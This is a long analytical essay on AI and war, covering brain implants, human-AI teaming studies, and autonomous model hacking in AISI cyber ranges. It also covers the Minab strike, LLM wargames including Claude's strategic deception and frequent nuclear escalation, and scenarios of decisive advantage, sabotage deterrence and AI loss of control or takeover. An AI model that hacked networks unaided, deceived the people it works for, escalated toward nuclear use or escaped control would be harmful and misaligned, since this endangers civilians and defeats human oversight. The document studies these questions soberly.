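Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, had 21 patients in early 2026, according to The Debrief. UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026) lists seven who had surgery at a London hospital in the last three months of 2025. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a shop's blog post, gives a later total of 26 in about two and a half years, or roughly ten patients a year. A rival, Paradromics (2026), announced in September that its first trial participant had used an implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

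Musk announced on the last day of 2025 that Neuralink planned to begin "high-volume production" and almost completely automate its implant surgery in 2026, but the patient count has grown slowly since. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the leading companies are only now moving from early feasibility studies to the pivotal trials that regulators require.

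An implant would help a healthy soldier only if it worked better than the soldier's hands. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient could steer a cursor at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while its own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is a great gain for someone who is paralysed, but a healthy soldier would need brain surgery and would then be slightly slower than with a mouse. An implant would be more useful if it let a pilot do something that hands can't, such as direct several aircraft at once. In 2018 a volunteer used an implant to command three simulated aircraft, which showed that this may be possible, but not that it works better than a keyboard or spoken orders.

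The risks are also hard to judge. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published studies and found that they were small, that some patients appeared in more than one, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete. The known problems include wound complications, changes in the implanted materials, and the loss of abilities that patients had come to depend on. An army would have to plan for that last problem, since a soldier trained to work through an implant might be of little use when it failed.

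In 2018 DARPA started a programme called Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, which aimed to give healthy service members a nonsurgical interface for controlling drones or defending computer networks. Harrell's result came from a surgical implant in a patient who needed it.

In 2025, China's government published a plan to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces by 2027, mainly for medicine and industry. Less is public about its military work. In 2021, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, which it accused of supporting military uses of biotechnology, including "purported brain-control weaponry". US officials did not describe a working device.

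*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a study for the US Defense Department, predicted two-way links to the brain by 2050 or earlier, with civilian demand driving the technology. So far, patients and medical companies are leading its development, as predicted. It is too early to check the date.

The UK Ministry of Defence made a bolder prediction in *Human Augmentation*, a 2021 report it wrote with the German armed forces: future wars would be won by whoever best combined people and machines, rather than by whoever had the most advanced technology. Armies have begun to combine the two, as Maven's 100,000 users show, but with screens rather than implants. Whether the combination wins wars depends on how much people still add to what machines can do alone.

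### People and AI, together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on what people add to machines. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. The tasks included diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews.

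They expressed each result as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation. Negative numbers in the table mean the combination did worse.

| What the combination was compared with | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
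| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creating something new | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

People did better with AI's help, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

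Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments. If so, people will help with fewer and fewer tasks as AI improves. Where people improve on the machine's results today, as in the bird experiment, they may make them worse in a few years, as in the hotel reviews. This is the best evidence that hybrids will eventually give way to machines alone.

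Chess programs are already so strong that a human partner adds little. Human help mattered more in 2005, when two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also played with computer help.

A later medical trial fits the same pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those who could not had 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the researchers had prepared GPT-4's instructions carefully, and whoever wrote the cases had already picked out the relevant facts, which is part of a doctor's work.

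These results may not apply directly to war. None of the tasks described here had an enemy trying to mislead the machine. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where a partnership might matter most. It compared each partnership with the person or the AI, whichever scored better alone. That is a demanding standard because the better performer is picked after the scores are known, while a commander may not know in advance whether to trust the staff or the software.

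The division of labour may also matter. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either partner alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results this could easily be chance. Military hybrids often work the first way, with software proposing a target and an officer approving it. The evidence is therefore least favourable to the arrangement armies call keeping a human in the loop.

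### A machine that attacks unaided

In hacking, a machine can now carry out a whole attack without help. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether models can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

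By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its designers had not planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models had to take over the research department's Windows systems, starting without login credentials. They were given only that goal, so they formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and at a cost of $168.

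The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if they already had a foothold. The result shows that a machine can move through and take control of a hardened network, but not that it could get in from outside or evade active defenders.

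The institute's test also leaves open whether a skilled hacker working with GPT-6.2 Astra would do better than the model alone. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though the institute thought that a person steering them might improve the results. Some press coverage contrasted the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months it took to create the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, so it doesn't show how human attackers compare with AI ones.

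Attackers may choose machines alone because they are cheap, even if human judgment would improve each run. An attacker could launch 100 such runs for less than $20,000, and a person who had to approve every step would slow them all down. But a run of 15 hours leaves time for someone to set the aim, check in occasionally and stop an attack. People might therefore still help choose what to attack after they no longer help decide how.

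### What the human added at Minab

A person can have the final say and still add very little. A targeting error in the 2026 war against Iran shows how this might happen, although AI's role in it is disputed. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, and most of those killed were children. A UN mission put the number of dead at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

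By March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data, according to press reports. The American military had listed the building as part of a naval facility. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a software tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one corrected the entry.

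Officials may have had other chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources said that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned officials to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

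Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. In September, Bloomberg reported a different account from officials involved in the unpublished review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, they said that too much reliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. The article's headline overstates this account, in which AI was only one of several causes.

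Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both may be right. The software could have recommended the school because of an entry that people had failed to correct, and an officer could then have approved the target. In that case, what the officer was able to add to the software's recommendation matters more than whether to blame the human or the machine.

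An officer who sees only the software's version of a target can't correct a mistake in the data behind it. Semafor notes that comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. But reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to compare them. Suppose 20 of the software's 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who make their own enquiries might catch half of those errors, while reviewers who consult only the database behind the errors may miss all 20, however long they spend.

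Human approval also depends on how much time reviewers have for each target. According to Semafor, Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, although The New York Times reported that Claude identifies points of interest and does not itself create targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 people sharing the work around the clock could give each target 72 minutes of one person's attention. The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the speed of the software. Cutting staff while speeding up the machines weakens human approval even if the rules stay the same.

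The strike is only partly evidence against human judgment, because the analyst who spotted the change in 2019 knew something that the target database did not contain, and the organisation failed to pass it on. Software that routinely compared satellite images might also have spotted the change. The Minab strike suggests that hybrids can fail to use what their people know, but we can't tell from it whether machines alone would have done better.

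### An experiment that could decide it

An exercise that assigned the same missions at random to people alone, machines alone and hybrids would be much better evidence than any of these cases. Each force would need the same information, and the opponent would have to be free to deceive it and change tactics. Organisers would count missions accomplished, losses and civilians harmed. They would also need to try several ways of dividing the work within hybrids, because a hybrid in which a person approves everything may do worse than one in which the person and the machine have separate tasks.

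The exercise would have to be repeated as the machines improved. If hybrids still beat machines alone after several generations of better models, they would look like a lasting kind of fighter. If adding a human stopped helping or began to hurt, as in the hotel-review experiment, hybrids would be a passing stage, at least for those missions. The result could easily differ between hacking a network and holding a town. Zero Energy would be a cheap place to start, with a live security team defending the network and human hackers joining some of the runs.

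A smaller experiment could test whether human approval is a real check on targeting. Researchers could plant known mistakes in a list of simulated targets, including some like the school at Minab, where the only sign of the error was outside the database. Officers would review the list at the speed of an actual campaign, then again with more time and access to other sources. If they stopped no more of the mistakes at campaign speed than an automatic check did, their review would add nothing to the machine's choice of targets. Human review would be worth keeping if officers stopped many more mistakes with extra time, but only if the army was willing to slow down enough to give them that time.

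## Do machines decide about war as people do?

Deciding about war includes choosing whether to fight, how far to escalate and when to give up, as well as approving targets. If the nature of war stays the same whoever fights it, machines should make these choices much as people do. Payne's argument from evolved psychology implies that they would choose differently, because they lack the fear and loss aversion that shape human strategy.

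Researchers have begun to test whether machines decide about war as people do by having language models, the technology behind chatbots, play wargames. In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict. Human experts played the same game in only one of the studies described here, so most comparisons with people rely on history.

### The wargames of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios. One began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict.

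All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. They built up weapons against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear ones. Some produced justifications based on deterring enemies or the advantage of striking first. But some of the escalation may have come from another model, GPT-3.5, which described each day what the countries' actions had led to. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in such games a model's words can determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

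*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people directly. In its war game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired, causing casualties among a Chinese maritime militia, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams.

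The models resembled the experts overall but differed on particular actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. The models were more warlike than the experts in some choices but not in others. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. After a cautious first move, human teams turned aggressive 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

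The models were worst at imitating human variety. Their simulated team members rarely disagreed, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change a team's choices. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. This is a good reason not to substitute models for people in wargames, but it doesn't show how machines would decide for themselves.

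### Nuclear crises with newer models

In 2026, Payne simulated 21 crises between two nuclear-armed states, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each side announced what it would do but could then do something else. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

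Claude was the most skilful deceiver, and its tactic is one that human leaders would recognise. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict approached nuclear use, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust.

The models also predicted their opponents' moves fairly well. Claude's forecasts of the other side's next move were off by 85 points on average, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But the models sometimes identified a warning sign and failed to act on it, as people do. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

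None of the models ever accepted defeat, though a losing side sometimes reduced the violence. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight.

This result is consistent with two explanations. The machine may have picked up human loss aversion, the tendency to gamble more when losing, which Payne had expected machines to lack. Or it may only be calculating, since even a desperate move can't make the outcome worse when the game is about to end in certain defeat.

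The models differed most clearly from people in their use of nuclear weapons. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's move more extreme and once because Gemini chose it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also accepts that 80 years is a short record, and that human leaders might use nuclear weapons under enough pressure.

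### The same model in different games

Some of this behaviour may come from the rules of Payne's game. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that conceded would usually lose territory. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities had its full effect only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. The models didn't have the numbers behind these rules, but they did have the results of earlier turns. One briefing also told leaders that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 held back and lost under the same scoring when it had no deadline.

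League and Dawson (2026) changed the game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and got a very different result. Their models led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The models could make any move they could describe and had no assigned goal. They made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

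League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the goals they receive rather than a disposition to escalate. They contrast this with the view of analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that contains much more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that their results can't settle the matter. They also don't know whether the missing goal or the freedom to invent moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

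A much larger test also found less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on thousands of versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, while the rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% across models.

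The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% of those for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than prejudice. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

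The multiple-choice format affected some answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, although most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list. On arms control, all 14 such answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. The study also had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear war more or less often than the models.

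In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a starker choice. Alpha and Beta are competing for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. In the final round, the model advises Alpha, whose leaders expect to win. Launching guarantees victory, and Beta can't retaliate. In one version Alpha will lose unless it launches, in another the two are level, and in the third Alpha is already winning easily. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

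GPT-5.2 took part in three of these 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the situation.

| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne: crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues: one recommendation to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent: one decision, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

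The first two figures cover whole games, which offer many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But the last two both cover a single decision, and they are almost at opposite extremes. None of them can be used to forecast what a machine would do in a real crisis.

A model's decisions also depend on its disposition, not just its goal. In Touchent's game, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to win, like the other models. But when launching was the only way to avoid defeat, it launched in only 10% of runs with English prompts and accepted defeat in the rest.

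### Restraint learned from people

Touchent's main finding was that models showed more restraint in some languages than in others. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a further test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

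The prompts contained no moral language, but the models' reasoning in Japanese often did. In one run, Claude Sonnet declined to launch on the grounds that nothing justified the "moral cost". Touchent attributes this pattern to how often Japanese writing recalls the atomic bombings. Japanese even has words for pianos and streetcars that survived them. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Touchent couldn't inspect the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

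If the explanation is right, some of these models' restraint comes from people, and their aggression may too. Payne found that models reasoned about credibility and closing windows of opportunity without being told to. But they were presumably trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, so this is weak evidence that machines would arrive at human strategy by themselves. Payne's results are also weak evidence for his earlier view that machine strategy would be alien, because the most alien result, frequent nuclear use, depends so much on the game.

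A model also has nothing at stake in a wargame. Human players are safe too, but they can imagine losing their families and cities. This makes models a doubtful guide to how human leaders would behave. It matters less for predicting how models would advise a real government, because they would have nothing at stake there either.

### Where AI would enter a decision to go to war

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a government's decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine takes an action that amounts to starting a war. For example, an automated system might retaliate against a cyberattack, or two countries' underwater drones might escalate a chance encounter. The other is decision support, in which AI predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, but people make the final choice.

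Language models are more likely to influence decisions about war by advising people than by replacing them. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Models could still shape the advice that leaders receive. Companies already sell tools for decision support. According to Erskine and Miller, Scale AI, which helped to create the nuclear benchmark, promotes a military version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses.

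A leader might not notice how unstable the advice was. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model would recommend a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, a president who asked once would have a 40% chance of getting that advice and wouldn't know that asking again might produce a different answer.

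People also tend to trust and follow computer output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Erskine and Miller think human-sounding AI makes this worse, because leaders may mistake its output for careful judgment. They hold that language models cannot deliberate. That claim is disputable, but their warning doesn't depend on it, since leaders could also rely too heavily on a machine that reasons well. Matlin would keep wargames that use language models out of planning and policy unless outsiders can audit the case for their safety.

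### How to recognise a new kind of strategy

A better experiment would have people and models play the same crisis, with the same goals and the same freedom to invent moves. Researchers could then vary one thing at a time. To test for loss aversion, they could reuse the earlier example of a disputed valley and change only which side holds it at the start. A model that fought as hard to take the valley as to keep it would probably be deciding differently from people.

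A model that behaved like people might still be copying what they have written about nuclear war. Researchers could check by replacing the nuclear crisis with an unfamiliar story while keeping the choices and rewards the same. If the model's decisions changed, it was probably drawing on that writing; otherwise, it was more likely to be working from the choices and rewards themselves.

The most decisive test would use a system that had never read human strategy and learned only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned chess. If it also learned to bluff, build a reputation and limit its threats, then those habits would come from conflict itself and not just from the human mind, which is what the continuity view implies. If it regularly beat human experts by methods they could neither predict nor explain afterwards, that would be good evidence of a new kind of strategy.

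## Could one actor become dominant, and would rivals fight to prevent it?

A machine that regularly outplayed human strategists would be most valuable to a government whose rivals had nothing like it. If the gap were large enough to dominate every rival, that government would have a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage could disappear after a few years, though people often assume that whoever gained it would keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition under which the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. Gaining the advantage and keeping it need separate arguments. The attempt to get ahead could also cause a war, even if a decisive advantage turned out to be impossible, because rivals would act on what they feared.

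### How a small lead could grow

The case for a runaway lead is that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. A laboratory whose models are slightly better at research can use them to build the next models sooner, and those will be better still. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) imagines an AI that takes a month to write a doctoral dissertation as good as a human's. Its owner could run a thousand copies at once and use their discoveries to improve it. He thinks the step from the first AI that surpasses humans to a superintelligent singleton might take less than a year.

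Suppose one country is six months ahead of another in AI, and research in each becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. In the six months before the second country reaches that level, the first makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the first country makes one year's worth. The speed-up therefore matters at least as much as the original lead. Zweibelson cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested that powerful AI could make scientific discovery 10 or even 100 times faster.

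*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that such a lead might bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its enemies, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power grids, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly" would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, because the country holding it could cancel out those weapons too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile.

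### What stands in the way

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Suppose a rival can launch 300 warheads in reply, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and if each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping them all is about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would require defences that let through no more than about one warhead in 6,000. The leader would also have to trust this figure without having tested its defences in a real nuclear war.

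Physical work would slow the leader down too. Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that scientists have to check new discoveries and factories have to build new weapons, and both can take years. Similar delays could affect AI research. If a laboratory spends half its research time waiting for experiments to run, an AI that does everything else 100 times faster will only about double the overall pace.

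Rivals can also copy the leader's technology. Zweibelson repeats an industry insider warning that most AI companies are highly vulnerable to theft, and considers a case in which China steals enough to stay three to six months behind. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if military capability increased extremely fast. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects.

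The British AI Security Institute's hacking tests give some idea of how long a laboratory's lead lasts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set a level in April 2026 that OpenAI's models passed within about eight months, although Anthropic may have improved just as much in that time. The tests cover only one skill, and they can't rule out a larger lead in models a company keeps to itself.

A country's lead is harder to measure than a laboratory's. A country with slightly weaker models but more chips could run more copies of them, so comparing only the best models would understate its strength. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. He writes that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. These views are not measurements of the gap, but a government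 would rely on such beliefs in deciding whether to attack.

A large American or Chinese lead in cyberattack or conventional war seems possible, especially if AI speeds up research tenfold. A decisive lead over a nuclear power is much less likely, because it would require both that speed-up and an almost perfect defence.

### Could the leader stay ahead?

A temporary lead becomes permanent only if it maintains itself or the leader uses it to hold everyone else back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not use those four years to stop the Soviet programme.

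RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) separates temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves. A company might have better models for a year and make a great deal of money before its rivals catch up. But if it spent the money on chips, used them to build still better models and earned even more from those, its lead could grow every year. This would work only while rivals couldn't buy, copy or steal the same chips and models.

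Holding others back would require something closer to conquest. The leader would have to find foreign AI projects, shut them down and make sure nobody restarted them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, which would help it sustain this effort. In a democracy, voters could also elect a government that no longer wanted to dominate anyone. Whether dominance lasts therefore depends on the leader's intentions and institutions as well as its technology. A country could win a decisive advantage and then let it lapse, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly.

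### A state, a company or the AI itself

Most of these writers picture a state as the dominant actor, because states have armies and nuclear weapons. In the United States, however, private companies build the most capable AI. Patell and Guest expect the distinction between states and companies to matter less than it seems. The government can buy what companies make, and it has already offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that companies have closer ties to the state than they do. After a DeepMind program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

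A company could still matter in its own right if its technology advanced faster than the government's understanding of it. In one of Zweibelson's fictional scenarios, the American government claims emergency powers and seizes OpenAI's most advanced system in 2027. He also considers a world in which many companies develop such systems and the technology spreads through open or stolen software. That would make any one company less likely to dominate, but it could give small armed groups the powers of a state.

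Katzke and Futerman think the real winners of an AI race might be the few people who controlled the AI. An AI that could defeat a foreign superpower would also give them enormous power at home. Courts and legislatures would be much less able to restrain someone whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials, so a country that won the race could still lose its democracy.

The AI might also become the dominant actor itself. A system strong enough to defeat the world's most powerful armed forces could presumably defeat those of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of such a system. They argue that anyone who believes it would provide a decisive advantage has to take the danger seriously, because the power behind that advantage would also make losing control dangerous.

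### The race between would-be singletons

Zweibelson described a "singleton arms race" in 2023. In his example, the United States, Israel and China are all close to building a superintelligent AI. The first one completed might persuade the other countries to abandon their projects in return for its protection, or it might start a nuclear war to eliminate its rivals before they were ready. He contrasts this with the Cold War, when the decision-makers on both sides were people who shared a human outlook on life and death. A government facing a machine could not assume that the machine feared the same things it did.

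By 2026 he expected the race to reach its critical period much sooner, in 2027–30. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* he urges the "Free World" (the Western democracies) to win. He fears that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to destroy all opposition. His strategy is to gain a lead and protect it by keeping research secret, restricting exports of advanced chips and building critical infrastructure in the United States. He thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short. One or two years might allow the winner to develop its AI more cautiously, and a longer lead would make no further difference.

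Zweibelson raises the main objection himself. A country that is losing the race may be able to stop the winner only just before the winner can use its new AI, which gives the loser a reason to strike then, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A longer lead, such as two years, would give the winner time to be careful, but it would make this problem worse because the loser would have longer to realise that it was losing.

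Secrecy might hide the moment of greatest danger, but rivals who couldn't see how close the leader was to dominance might attack too early. The strategy works best if rivals know that they are behind but not how close they are to defeat, and a leader can't easily reveal one while hiding the other. Zweibelson's own fictional scenarios end badly. In one, the United States hands its defences to an AI in May 2030, and within 12 hours China's AI judges this a near-certain threat. The two systems destroy each other and almost all modern technology.

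He also doubts that the winners would control what they had built. He considers using weaker, trusted AI to monitor a stronger one, but expects that people might not notice when the stronger one turned against them. If he is right, his case for winning rests mainly on how much worse an authoritarian victory would be. That difference shrinks if neither government could control the AI.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

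Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can stop a takeover early, without fighting a full war. If a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, the others can sabotage its project. They might secretly corrupt the training of a model or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage deters every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already in this position.

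In the bargaining model, a declining state fights because it can't trust its rising rival to be generous later. Sabotage gives such a state a less destructive option, since it can stop the rival's rise without damaging anything else. As a precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so.

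MAIM works only if each side can see how close the other is to a dangerous system, knows which actions will bring sabotage, and recognises limited sabotage as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making data centres more transparent, placing them far from cities, and stating clearly in advance how a response would escalate.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues reply that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and because progress comes in small steps, there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also use the technology to block the attack. Each side would then watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and be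 ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

The first objection is weaker against cyberattacks than against bombs. A saboteur doesn't need to destroy every data centre if they can spoil one crucial training run, and AI models have become very good at breaking into networks. But defenders can use the same models, and a state whose training run failed might not know whether to blame an enemy or its own engineers, in which case the sabotage would delay the project without deterring anyone. The lack of a clear threshold is harder to answer. Two experts could examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it was dangerous, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

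### Why the premises of the race count against racing

Supporters of a race to build superintelligence believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack on chip factories and data centres to permanent subjection. The attacker would be gambling that the leader would not answer with nuclear weapons, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war.

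A state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, which contradicts the second premise. The state might keep its project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the race is close and victory uncertain. The last situation may explain why the United States and China have so far competed without attacking each other's data centres. Mazarr's explanation, that neither expects a sudden decisive moment, fits equally well.

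Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, because even the winner risks war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race whatever the other did. Suppose each side values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

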